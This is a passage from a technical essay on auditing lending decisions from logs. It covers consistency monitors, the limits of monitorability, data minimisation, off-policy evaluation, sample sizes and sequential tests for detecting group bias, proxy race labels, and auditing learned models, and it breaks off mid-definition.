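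distance(x, x′) ≤ ε implies distance(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

For a lender that only approves or refuses, δ is simple because two decisions either match or don't. Each time the lender decides an application, Clemont searches for past applicants within ε of this one who got the opposite decision, and returns all of them for a person to review.

Most of the engineering goes into making that search fast. One method divides each numerical feature into intervals of width ε. Suppose income is the only feature and ε is $100 a month. An applicant with a monthly income of $2,850 falls in the interval from $2,800 to $2,900, and anybody else in that interval is close enough. Applicants in a neighbouring interval may or may not be. Someone with $2,940 is within $100, but someone with $2,990 is not. Clemont can therefore compute exact distances only for applicants in the neighbouring intervals and skip all the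 intervals further away.

Another method keeps old cases in a searchable index and recent ones in a short list, which Clemont checks one by one. Clemont rebuilds the index only when the list reaches a set length, because rebuilding it after every decision would take too long.

Gupta and colleagues ran the monitor on standard fairness datasets with models from two earlier studies. On 1,000 records of German credit applicants, it found a conflicting past case for 0.0% of decisions by one study's baseline model and 2.9% of decisions by the other's. On about 6,200 records from COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, the figures for the two baseline models were 1.8% and 55.4%. Training a model to be fair generally reduced the number of conflicts.

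The monitor was fast enough at this scale. An index-based search took at most 1.21 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, even with 48,800 records, and comparing each new case with every old one was faster still. Image classifiers take about 150,000 input values per picture, far more than a lender's record contains, and monitoring them required a machine with 256 GB of memory and up to a few seconds per decision.

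The results depend heavily on how the auditor measures similarity. In the fairness tests, two people counted as similar only if they were close on every feature. If the lender's auditor includes postal district as a feature, applicants from different districts may never count as similar, and the monitor would then not flag a model that penalises district 14. Leaving the district out makes those applicants comparable. Whether to include it is an ethical judgement about which differences may justify a different decision, and Clemont takes this choice as an input.

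A flagged pair also doesn't prove unfairness. The lender's written rule approves an applicant with $3,010 a month and refuses one with $2,990. With ε at $100, Clemont would flag this pair, and it would flag similar pairs under any rule that turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such boundaries make it difficult to require consistency for every possible pair. Their version checks only the pairs that arise in practice, so the boundary causes no problem if nobody near it applies, but a busy lender probably receives such applications every day.

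Checking only real pairs can miss violations. Gupta and colleagues prove that a run with no inconsistent pairs does not show that the model is consistent for all possible applicants, although a single inconsistent pair shows that it is not. Suppose the trained lender would have approved the 10:42:07 applicant if the application had come from district 3. If nobody with similar finances ever applied from district 3, the log contains no pair to flag, and the auditor would have to test the live model instead.

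### Promises that a matching case exists

A consistency rule forbids conflicting pairs, so finding one proves a breach. Other rules require every case to have a matching case, and these are much harder to monitor.

Suppose the lender secretly flags some applicants for suspected fraud and promises that its refusal letters will not reveal the flag. To keep that promise, every letter sent to a flagged applicant must match one sent to an unflagged applicant. If a flagged applicant receives a letter that nobody else has received, the monitor cannot report a breach, because an unflagged applicant may get the same letter later. If every letter so far has a match, the monitor still cannot confirm that the lender will keep its promise, because the next flagged applicant may get a unique letter.

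Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers requirements of the form

∀π ∃π′ □F(π, π′)

This means that for every trace π there is a trace π′ such that the relation F holds between them at every step. Such a requirement is non-monitorable exactly when some event does not stand in relation F to itself and every event has at least one possible partner under F. The letters meet both conditions, because a flagged applicant's letter cannot serve as its own match and any letter could in principle also go to someone unflagged.

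For any finite set of observations, the proof constructs two futures consistent with that set. In one, the system goes on to produce every possible trace, so every trace has a partner and the requirement holds. In the other, every trace continues with an event that does not match itself, so at that step no trace has a partner and the requirement fails. The monitor can therefore never reach a verdict.

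The theorem assumes black-box monitoring, in which the monitor has to treat every future as possible. Such a monitor must also account for traces the system has not yet produced, as Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties*. An auditor can relax the black-box assumption in two ways.

One way to make a verdict possible is to limit the number of traces, and Finkbeiner and colleagues recommend a bound for this reason. If the lender's promise covers each month's letters separately, then at the end of March the monitor can look for a match for every flagged applicant and give a verdict. Similarly, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that a monitor can easily check group disparities over a finite run, but not over an infinite one without further assumptions.

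The other is to use knowledge of the system. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, give the monitor a generator, a function that constructs traces so that the monitor need not wait for them. For the lender, it could list every letter the software can send to an unflagged applicant. If the unusual letter is not on the list, the lender has broken its promise. The list may safely include letters the lender never sends, but if it omits one the software can send, the monitor may report a breach that did not occur.

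### Data minimisation

Stucki and colleagues applied their theory to data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. They used an exact version of this principle for programs that receive inputs from several sources. It requires that any two different values of an input lead to different results for at least one combination of the other inputs. If no such combination exists, the program did not need data that distinguished the two values.

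The lender's written rule breaks this requirement. Incomes of $2,850 and $2,860 always lead to refusal, so the lender could have asked only whether income was at least $3,000. An auditor can see this immediately by reading the rule, but cannot establish it from the log alone. Showing that the difference never matters requires checking every possible combination of age, debt, district and loan size, and the log contains only the combinations that real applicants had.

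The team's monitor automates the check by first analysing the program's code and extracting a logical description of what the program does on each path. It then takes pairs of values from the log and uses a solver to look for other inputs that would make the difference between them affect the program's result. In one example, a program calculates a motorway toll from the number of passengers in a car and the hours at which it passes three stations. The program charges a higher rate from hour 9 to hour 17 and gives a discount for more than two passengers. The first logged car entered at hour 20 and paid 770, and the second entered at hour 2 and paid 616.

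Those fees differ because of the discount, so the difference doesn't show that the entry times were necessary. The solver establishes that hours 20 and 2 always produce the same fee if everything else is equal. The monitor reports a breach after two rows because the toll operator needed to know only that both cars entered at the night rate.

The team tested the monitor on four programs, including one for credit applications, using datasets of 100 rows each. When the inputs were random, the monitor reported a breach in all four programs, in an average of 0.6 seconds or less. Analysing the code beforehand took between 1.8 and 30.9 seconds. When a separate program had already reduced the inputs to what was necessary, the monitor's verdict was "?".

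With unlimited possible inputs, the monitor can never return "true" for data minimisation, even with full knowledge of the code, so a program that complies leaves it undecided forever. Loops also cause difficulty, since the analysis must either cut them off after a fixed number of rounds or rely on a programmer's description of what they do. Learned rules are likely to be harder still. Gupta and colleagues note that tools for proving the consistency of neural networks usually fail above 1,000 neurons.

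### The loan that the lender did not make

Some ethical questions depend on what would have happened if the lender had decided differently. To test for equality of opportunity among applicants who would repay, for example, an auditor needs to know how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but the log records repayments only for people who got loans.

More data of the same kind will not help if the lender's policy is deterministic, meaning that the same application always gets the same decision. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains that the log then contains no information about the results of decisions the policy never makes. The exception is applicants near the income cutoff. If those with $3,010 a month usually repay, those with $2,990 probably would have too, but the auditor can infer very little from this about someone with $1,500.

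The lender can learn more by making some decisions at random and recording the probability of each. Suppose its model scores applicants from 0 to 1 and the lender normally approves those above 0.7. It now approves each applicant scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 with probability 0.1. For these applicants, the log needs a new field for the probability of the decision made, which is 0.1 for an approval and 0.9 for a refusal. This field is separate from the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay, which the log might already contain.

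An auditor can use these probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the standard formula:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ (p_new / p_old) × R

Here N is the number of cases, R is the result of each, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new policies would choose the decision in the log. Suppose 1,000 people apply in the band, the lender approves 100 of them, and 80 repay. Let R be 1 for a repaid loan and 0 otherwise. A new policy would approve everybody, so each approval has weight 1 / 0.1 = 10 and each refusal has weight 0. The estimate is 10 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.8, so about 80% of people in the band would repay.

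In this case, the auditor could have divided 80 by 100. The auditor needs the weights when the probabilities vary. If the lender approves half of the applicants near 0.7 but only a tenth of those near 0.6, the stronger applicants will be overrepresented among borrowers. Weights of 2 and 10 correct for this, but only if the lender recorded the probabilities.

Small approval probabilities make the estimate unreliable. If the lender approves one applicant in a hundred, it makes about ten loans in the band and each repaid loan has a weight of 100. One extra default then lowers the estimate by ten percentage points. If the probability is zero, the lender makes no loans in the band, so there are no repayments to weight.

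How the lender distributes the randomness also matters. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service that recommends one of 10,000 items. When it chose at random among ten promising items, 1,000 observations gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 observations of random choices among all the items, because the policy they wanted to evaluate also favoured promising items. If a company knows neither which policy it will evaluate nor which choices do well, choosing among all options with equal probability protects best against the worst case.

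Randomising loan decisions can do more harm than randomising recommendations, because a bad loan can leave a borrower in debt for years. Refusing qualified applicants at random would also be hard to defend. A lender might therefore randomise only by approving a few extra applicants just below its threshold, but the auditor would then learn nothing about those far below it. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) offers a way to limit the extra data needed, by choosing data that complements the existing log.

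### Facts with no column

An audit module can test only what the log's fields describe. If a refusal letter insults the applicant but the log records only "letter sent", the module will find nothing wrong. Arfelt and colleagues encountered this limit with the data protection regulation, where they wrote formulas for parts of eight of its 99 articles. Many of the other articles deal with matters such as regulators' powers, not a company's handling of data. But some rules on data handling, such as the requirement that personal data be accurate, need a person's interpretation.

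Even the formulas test less than the law requires. A module can check that the company told people about its data collection, but not that the message contained the right information. It can also check that the company claimed a legal ground before using someone's data, but not that the claim would hold up in court. Arfelt and colleagues suggest that software check every case for the required steps while human auditors inspect samples of the documents, which at the lender would mean reading some of the letters.

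A log can reveal an omission when something recorded in it creates a duty. A refusal on 2 June must be reviewed by 2 July, so the log shows that the review is missing. But if a member of staff tells a caller from district 14 not to bother applying, the lender's log has no row for that person, and no rule about applications will detect what happened.

Whether an auditor can infer such an event depends on what else it affects. Bollig compares several small systems in which the observer cannot see an error directly. In some, the error leads to a visible event later, or leaves a gap where the observer expected an entry. The observer can then infer the error, although in one system the delay has no upper limit. In another, runs with and without the error look identical, so no analysis can separate them. The discouraged caller might complain, or might have received a reference number that is now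 missing from the sequence. If neither happened, the auditor needs a separate source, such as phone records or test callers.

A log also may not reveal motives. Two managers might each set the income threshold at $3,000, one because poorer borrowers default more often and the other to keep out recent immigrants. If the same people apply to both, their logs will be identical, and each decision will follow a rule that may be legal. The log could contain a clue, for instance if the second manager raised the threshold a week after applications from immigrants increased, but proving the motive would take emails, minutes or testimony. A "reason" field helps only if the reason entered is true.

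Harm may also appear after the log's last relevant entry, or in someone else's records. An approved borrower may skip meals to keep up the payments, which looks like a success in the lender's log. A refused applicant may turn to a loan shark. If ten lenders use similar models, all of them may refuse the same person, but each log will contain only one ordinary refusal. Credit registers and follow-up surveys could fill some of these gaps. The auditor would still have to ask whether a different decision would have prevented the harm. The lender's own log can help answer that only where the lender's decisions involved some randomness.

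| Class of violation | Can a log reveal it? | What else does the auditor need? | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event | Yes, once it happens | A field for every fact in the rule | A refusal has no recorded reason |
| Missed deadline | Yes, once the time has passed | Reliable times | No review takes place within 30 days |
| Open-ended duty | No | A deadline or a closing date | A refused applicant is still waiting for an "eventual" review |
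| Inconsistent decisions | Only between real cases | A measure of similarity, and live access to test other pairs | Two applicants with similar finances get opposite decisions |
| Group disparity | Yes, over a finite period | Group membership and enough decisions | The lender approves far fewer women than men in March |
| Missing match | No, while new cases can arrive | A closed batch or knowledge of the program | Only flagged applicants get a certain letter |
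| Unnecessary data | Not from the log alone | Analysis of the program | The lender asks for exact income but uses only a threshold |
| Wrong choice between decisions | Not if the policy is deterministic, except near its boundary | Some random decisions with recorded probabilities | Refused applicants would have repaid |
| Breach outside the logged vocabulary | No | A new field or a human reader | A refusal letter insults the applicant |
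| Unrecorded omission | Only if it leaves a gap or a later sign | Phone records, complaints or test callers | Staff discourage a caller from applying |
| Bad motive for a permitted act | No, though it may contain clues | Emails, minutes or testimony | A manager sets a threshold to exclude immigrants |
| Later or displaced harm | Rarely | Follow-up data and a fair comparison | A refused applicant turns to a loan shark |

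## How many decisions does it take to detect bias against a group?

Group bias is a difference between rates, so an audit module has to estimate it from many decisions. Opposite decisions on two similar applicants can prove that a lender is inconsistent, but not that it treats women as a group worse than men.

Demographic parity compares approval rates. Reading the vertical bar as "given that the applicant is", the gap is

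P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)

Equalized odds makes the comparison twice, once among applicants who would repay and once among those who would default:

P(approved | man, would repay) − P(approved | woman, would repay)

P(approved | man, would default) − P(approved | woman, would default)

Exact demographic parity requires the first gap to be zero, and equalized odds requires the other two to be zero. Equality of opportunity is the half of equalized odds that concerns applicants who would repay. Checking demographic parity requires the log to record each decision, the applicant's group and the time. Checking equalized odds also requires a field for whether each applicant repaid, or would have.

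A model can satisfy one measure and fail the other badly. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One model, trained for demographic parity, gave men and women positive predictions at rates 0.4 percentage points apart. Among people who did earn more than $50,000, the gap was 32.3 points.

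### Estimating the gap

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in March, and the lender approves 600 men and 550 women, a gap of five percentage points. If the constraint concerns only what happened in March, the auditor needs no statistical test. Usually, though, the auditor wants to know whether the lender's way of deciding favours men, and March is only a sample of its decisions. A lender whose method doesn't favour men could still approve more men in a given month because of who happened to apply.

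The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.7 to 9.3 points. It excludes zero, so the auditor has evidence of some gap, but the gap could be trivial or serious. The auditor was also fairly lucky to detect it, since with true rates of 60% and 55%, an auditor using a sample of this size would find a statistically significant gap only about 62% of the time.

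Auditors often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of applicants needed from each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take many more applicants to detect. Detecting the difference between rates of 60% and 50% takes about 385 applicants per group, while 60% and 58% takes about 9,500.

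An audit needs more applications when the groups differ in size. If women make up a tenth of the applicants, the auditor needs a total of about 8,600 applications, compared with 3,060 when the groups are equal. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that earlier guidance had neglected unequal group sizes.

A tolerance makes bias even harder to detect. The lender's rule allows a gap of five points, so if the true gap is exactly five, no amount of data will show a breach. If the true rates are 60% and 53%, the auditor has to distinguish a gap of seven points from one of five, which takes about 9,600 applicants per group.

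These figures rely on a normal approximation, which works well for samples this large. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds for any sample size and any approval rate, as long as the decisions are independent. With 1,000 applicants per group, its margin on the gap is 6.1 points, compared with 4.3 from the normal approximation. Reaching 80% power with it takes about 2,520 applicants per group. Many fairness monitors bound each group's rate separately and then subtract. This is simpler, but it widens the margin to 9.4 points and raises the number needed for 80% power to about 5,040 per group.

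### Checking again and again

The figure of 1,530 applies when the auditor chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. A continuous audit may test every day, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals lose their coverage guarantee when the auditor can stop at any time.

Suppose the lender is perfectly fair and the auditor tests each month's new applications at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the auditor instead tests the whole growing log ten times at even intervals, the chance is about 19%, because the samples overlap. An auditor who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

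*Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes two guarantees that a monitor might offer. Let δ be the permitted probability of error, say 5%. After each decision, the monitor reports an interval that should contain the true value. The monitor is pointwise sound if

for every time t, P(the interval at time t contains the true value) ≥ 1 − δ

and uniformly sound if

P(for every time t, the interval at time t contains the true value) ≥ 1 − δ

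A pointwise sound monitor gives an auditor who picks a day in advance at least a 95% chance of a correct interval on that day, but over an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. An auditor who intends to act on the first alarm needs a uniformly sound monitor, which has at least a 95% chance of never being wrong.

For one group with a fixed approval rate, the margins after t applications are

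pointwise: √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

uniform: √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t)

At 1,000 applications and δ = 5%, these margins are 4.3 and 9.4 points. Applying the uniform formula to men and women separately, with half the permitted error for each, gives a margin of 19.6 points on the gap between them. The auditor would need about 19,800 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 55%, roughly thirteen times the textbook figure.

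Another way to make a monitor uniformly sound is to divide the permitted error among all the checks it will ever make. The monitor in *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) divides the permitted error equally among the groups, then assigns half of each group's share to the first check, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These fractions add up to one, so the total error never exceeds the limit, however long the monitor runs.

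### Betting against the lender

Sequential tests can do much better than these general bounds. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed one around an imaginary sceptic who bets that the lender is unfair. The sceptic starts with $1. Before each round, she chooses a stake λ, and then the module reveals the decisions on one man and one woman. It counts an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and multiplies her wealth by

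1 + λ × (decision on the man − decision on the woman)

If λ is 0.1, her wealth rises by 10% when the lender approves the man and refuses the woman, and falls by 10% in the opposite case. If both get the same decision, her wealth doesn't change. If λ is negative, she is betting that the lender favours women.

If the lender approves men and women at the same rate, no betting strategy can make the auditor's expected wealth grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth *ever* reaches $20 is then at most 1/20. She can therefore check after every pair, raise the alarm at $20, and keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

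If the lender is biased, her wealth tends to grow. With approval rates of 60% and 55%, the man alone gets a loan in 27% of pairs and the woman alone in 22%. The best constant stake is about 0.10, and a sceptic who knew this would reach $20 after roughly 1,200 pairs on average. A real module doesn't know the rates, so it adjusts the stake from past results and takes longer. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs is at most proportional to

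(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α))

where Δ is the true gap and α is the permitted false alarm rate. To allow a tolerance of ε, the module splits the money between two games, one for each direction of bias, and subtracts ε from the difference in every round. In the bound, Δ − ε then replaces Δ.

On credit, census and health insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with a conventional test repeated after every batch of decisions. Without a correction for repetition, the conventional test was occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. With a correction that halved the permitted error for each new batch, it was generally slower than the betting test. They did not compare the betting test with other sequential tests, so the results are mainly evidence against repeating a conventional test.

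Pitsiorlas and colleagues used a different sequential test to measure how many decisions an auditor needs with a five-point tolerance. The auditor took cases in random order from a fixed pool until the evidence crossed a threshold, up to a maximum of 4,000. The results for one of their models, over 20 runs per row, were:

| Measure and dataset | True gap | Mean number of cases | Runs without a verdict |
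|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, Adult census data | 17.2 points | 191 | 0% |
| Demographic parity, California census data | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 25% |
| Equal opportunity, Adult census data | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 80% |
| Equal opportunity, California census data | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 30% |

The number of decisions needed depends on how far the gap between groups is from the tolerance. A gap of 17.2 points is obvious within a few hundred cases, but the auditor usually can't reach a conclusion when the gap is 7.5 points. Equal opportunity is also harder to test because only people with the favourable outcome count, which left 3,362 cases in the Adult pool.

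Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that a fixed-sample test got the equal opportunity verdict on the Adult data right every time. The test could hardly have been wrong, because it used all 3,362 cases and the "true" gap came from those same cases. The stopping thresholds in their study also lack the exact guarantee that Ville's inequality gives the betting test.

### When the lender can change

So far we have assumed that each group's approval rate stays constant, but rates can shift when lenders retrain their models or their applicants change. The betting test's false alarm guarantee still holds if both rates move together. The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but it may miss one that opens in June and closes in July. An alarm means only that the lender has been unfair at some point, and the gap may have closed since.

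It is impossible to predict whether a lender will be fair in the long run without assuming something about how it can change. *Algorithmic Fairness* shows this with coins. One coin always lands tails, and another lands tails for the first *k* tosses and heads after that, where *k* can be any number. After a million tails, the observer may have the first coin, whose long-run share of heads is 0, or one that switches on the next toss, whose share is 1. More tosses don't help, because *k* could always be larger. Similarly, a lender that has treated men and women identically for ten years might refuse every woman starting tomorrow, and no finite log can rule that out.

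A guarantee becomes possible once the auditor can assume one of the following:

| Assumption | What it requires | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | Each group's approval probability never changes | Present and long-run fairness |
| Visible Markov chain | The next event depends only on the current state, by fixed probabilities, and the monitor sees every state | Fairness now and over a finite future |
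| Hidden Markov chain | As above, but the monitor sees only part of the state and knows how quickly the system forgets its past | Long-run fairness |
| Known additive change | The monitor knows how much each event shifts the rate, though not where the rate began | Present fairness |

A monitor that wrongly assumes a fixed approval rate can misjudge the long-run rate. Suppose a lender has two modes, approving 90% of applicants in one and 10% in the other, and very rarely switches between them. It approves half of applicants in the long run, but if it stays in the first mode for months, the monitor might report a narrow interval around 90%. A monitor for hidden Markov chains avoids this by widening its interval according to the mixing time, which measures how long the system takes to settle into its long-run pattern. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness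 under Partial Observations*, also assume that the system has already settled, which they consider reasonable if it has been running for a long time.

For the trained lender, a fixed rate is plausible for a few weeks at a time. The auditor can use the log's version number to decide when to start a new estimate, but the log doesn't record when the applicants have changed. Change-point methods are designed to detect such changes. *KAISEN* (2026) applies one called CUSUM to fairness in medical risk models. CUSUM accumulates deviations from a baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Its user chooses how long the monitor should run on average before a false alarm, rather than getting a guarantee that one will probably never happen. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *KAISEN* is only an initial probe and describes itself as well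 short of a validated clinical tool.

### Experiments on simulated lenders

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) tested the additive assumption on a simulated bank. A borrower gains one credit point for repaying and loses one for defaulting, so each repayment or default moves the average score of a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor subtracts these known shifts from the scores it has seen to estimate the group's starting average, then adds them back to estimate the current average. It does this for both groups and reports an interval for the gap between their current averages.

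The team ran it with three starting gaps and two lending policies, one that maximised the bank's profit and one that also equalised opportunity in each round of decisions. The monitor's intervals tracked the true gap throughout, and each update took 3 microseconds. In the long run, the profit-maximising policy produced the fairer distribution of credit scores. Equalising opportunity can mean more loans to people in the weaker group who then default and lose credit-score points, a harm that monitoring approval rates alone would miss.

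A second simulation modeled an allocator that divides a few units of attention among places where incidents occur, as a child protection or pest control service might. Places that get no attention have more incidents in the next round. The monitor estimated whether incidents in two places were equally likely to be discovered. The tests used five places with six units of attention, or ten with ten, under three allocation policies. The monitor's intervals again followed the true values, and each update took 28 microseconds.

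Henzinger and colleagues plot these intervals but don't report how long the monitor took to detect a gap. Their error formula implies that it needs about 3,500 observations per group before the margin of error on the credit gap falls to a tenth of the scoring scale, which is manageable for a large bank. I find it harder to accept the assumption that shifts in credit scores are known, because real scores also change when people miss a phone bill or borrow elsewhere, and the bank's log records neither.

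*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) later simulated lending as a Markov chain. When the monitor could see every state, an update took 13.0 microseconds for demographic parity and 21.6 for equal opportunity. When part of the state was hidden, an update still took only 47 microseconds, but the monitor was nearly useless. The simulated bank had 171 hidden states, and the only available bound on its mixing time was about 170,590 steps. After some 700 million steps, the interval for demographic parity still ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible gap. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations, or centuries of data from a bank that handles a million applications a day.

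Much of that delay came from the loose bound. On a small artificial system, Henzinger and colleagues replaced a bound of about 205 steps with one of 7.45, which made the intervals much narrower. For a real lender, someone would have to justify such a bound from knowledge of the system, because the monitor does not check it.

### When nobody recorded the group

All of these methods need to know each applicant's group, and the lender's log has no such column. In the United States, lenders generally may not collect race or ethnicity for loans other than mortgages, for which they must. Auditors therefore often estimate it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examine the widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

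P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means that the method rescales the results so the probabilities for all groups add up to one. The formula assumes that, within a group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. US regulators still relied on such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics disputed whether the estimates could justify such serious consequences.

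Errors in the group labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the lender approves 60% of a majority group and 55% of a minority, but 10% of the applicants labelled as majority actually belong to the minority, and 30% of those labelled as minority belong to the majority. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the auditor will see approval rates of 59.5% and 56.5%. Detecting this three-point gap takes about 4,250 applicants per labelled group, instead of the 1,530 needed for the true five-point gap. More data will make the estimate more precise, but the estimate will still converge on three points.

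Labelling errors that *are* related to the decisions can make the estimated gap too large or too small. Majority applicants who live in a poor, mostly minority district are more likely to be mislabelled as minority applicants and also more likely to be short of money. When the lender refuses them, the auditor counts them as refused minority applicants, which exaggerates the gap. Xin and colleagues compared estimated with self-reported race for voters in North Carolina and checked whether the errors were related to car insurance prices in the voters' postal areas. The errors varied with an area's wealth and racial composition and remained correlated with prices after statistical controls. The estimated labels could therefore shrink or enlarge a disparity, even when most of them were correct.

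Xin and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. One reports the whole range of disparities consistent with the data, because surname and address alone don't determine a single figure. That range may be too wide to support a conclusion. The other, a method called BIRDiE, produces a corrected estimate. It assumes that surnames have no further connection with the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That assumption fails if a loan officer reacts to foreign-sounding names, which an auditor might be trying to detect.

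### When only borrowers can repay

Equalized odds is also hard to measure because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't depend on repayment. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 men, of whom 560 repay, and 550 of 1,000 women, of whom 520 repay. Among applicants *known* to have repaid, the approval rate is 100% for both sexes, because only approved applicants could repay. A module that used only these applicants' records would report perfect equality of opportunity for any lender.

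The true rates depend on how many of the 400 men and 450 women the lender refused would have repaid. If all the refused men would have repaid, the lender approved 560 of 960 creditworthy men, or 58%. If none would have, it approved 100%. For women, the range is 54% to 100%. The gap could be anywhere from 42 points in favour of women to 46 in favour of men, so the auditor cannot tell which group the lender favours.

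The same error is less obvious when a lender tests a new model on its old loans. The previous model approved all of those borrowers, so the test is poor evidence of how the new model will treat all applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent both accuracy and fairness for the full population.

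*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explores one remedy, which is to train a second model to predict the missing repayments. If that model learns from approved applicants, the auditor has to assume that refused applicants with the same recorded data would have repaid at the same rate. That assumption would be false if a loan officer refused people because of something the log didn't record. With a strict cutoff, the second model has no repayment data for applicants below it and can only extrapolate, unless the lender approves some of them at random, as described earlier.

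Even for borrowers, the repayment field fills slowly and at different times. A default can appear within months, while full repayment of a three-year loan normally takes three years. If the module counts only finished loans, defaulters will be overrepresented among recent borrowers. If it waits until every loan from a given month has ended, it will measure how the lender behaved three years earlier, possibly with a model the lender no longer uses.

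## What changes when the rules are learned?

An auditor measures last month's approval gap the same way whether an employee wrote the lender's rule or training produced it, because the calculation uses only the decisions. How the rule was made matters when the auditor wants to predict how the program will treat the next applicant.

### What a written rule gives an auditor

The lender's written rule requires a monthly income of at least $3,000. An auditor can question that rule before anybody applies and compare its text with the code. If a programmer typed "more than" instead of "at least", the program will refuse people who earn exactly $3,000, and the auditor can tell from the text that those refusals are mistakes. The rule also covers cases that have not come up yet, so the auditor knows the lender will refuse somebody who earns $2,411 even if nobody with that income has applied.

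A trained lending model has no written rule for whom to refuse. Its engineers trained it to predict repayment, but that goal does not determine whom it refuses. Two models trained for the same goal on the same loans can disagree about a particular person. If one of them refuses somebody with an income of $3,400 a month, there is no written rule to show that the refusal is a mistake. The auditor needs an outside standard to criticise it, such as the treatment of similar applicants. The lack of a written rule can also make it harder to say who should answer for the pattern in the model's decisions.

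The auditor can still examine the model's behaviour and perhaps its parameters. The parameters determine every decision, so anyone with a copy of the model can compute its answer for any applicant. But the auditor cannot read them as rules, and a value of 0.0372 in the middle of a neural network means nothing by itself. Behaviour is easier to understand but does not show how the model reaches its decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, points out that finding a request that defeats a chatbot's safeguard does not explain why the safeguard failed.

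An auditor who can observe only a system's behaviour must generalise from the decisions already seen. How far this is justified depends on which models could have produced those decisions.

### Eight checks or forty

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, all with different credit scores. The auditor knows each applicant's score and sex and can choose which of the lender's decisions to see, but the lender has agreed to reveal only a limited number.

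In one version, the auditor knows that the lender approves every applicant who scores at or above some cutoff, but not what the cutoff is. There are 201 possibilities, from approving nobody to approving all 200 applicants. The auditor first asks about the applicant with the 100th-highest score. If the lender approved that person, the cutoff is at or below that score. Either way, the auditor next asks about an applicant in the middle of the remaining range. Each answer removes about half of the possibilities, so the auditor can always find the cutoff with eight answers, since 2⁸ is 256, which is more than 201.

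The auditor then knows all 200 decisions, and therefore the exact gap between men and women, after checking 4% of the applicants. The choice of which scores to check matters, because eight picked at random would, on average, only narrow the cutoff to a stretch of about 40 scores.

In the other version, the lender's model could produce any pattern of approvals and refusals. The auditor checks 20 men and 20 women and finds 12 approvals in each group. The other 160 decisions could still be anything. If the lender approved all 80 remaining men and refused all 80 remaining women, the true approval rates would be 92% and 12%, and it could also do the reverse. The gap can therefore be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8, a range of width 1.6 out of a possible 2, even though this auditor has checked five times as many people.

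The range of 1.6 is wider than an ordinary confidence interval because it covers every model that gives those 40 answers, including one that the lender builds after learning whom the auditor checked. If the auditor picked the 40 applicants at random, the usual 95% confidence interval would extend only about 30 points either side of zero. That interval applies to a model whose answers were already fixed when the auditor chose the sample. Such a model would very rarely produce equal approvals in the sample if it had an 80-point gap.

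### Manipulation-proof auditing

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) asks what an auditor can guarantee when a company may change its model after the audit. It assumes the auditor knows the family of models the company uses, such as all linear models, and can query the company's current model, h\*, on a set of cases S. After the audit, the company may switch to any model in the family that gives the same answers on S. It has to keep those answers because the auditor could query S again.

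The models still open to the company form the consistent set, which computer scientists call the version space. If H is the family, the set is

H(h\*, S) = {h in H : h(x) = h\*(x) for every x in S}

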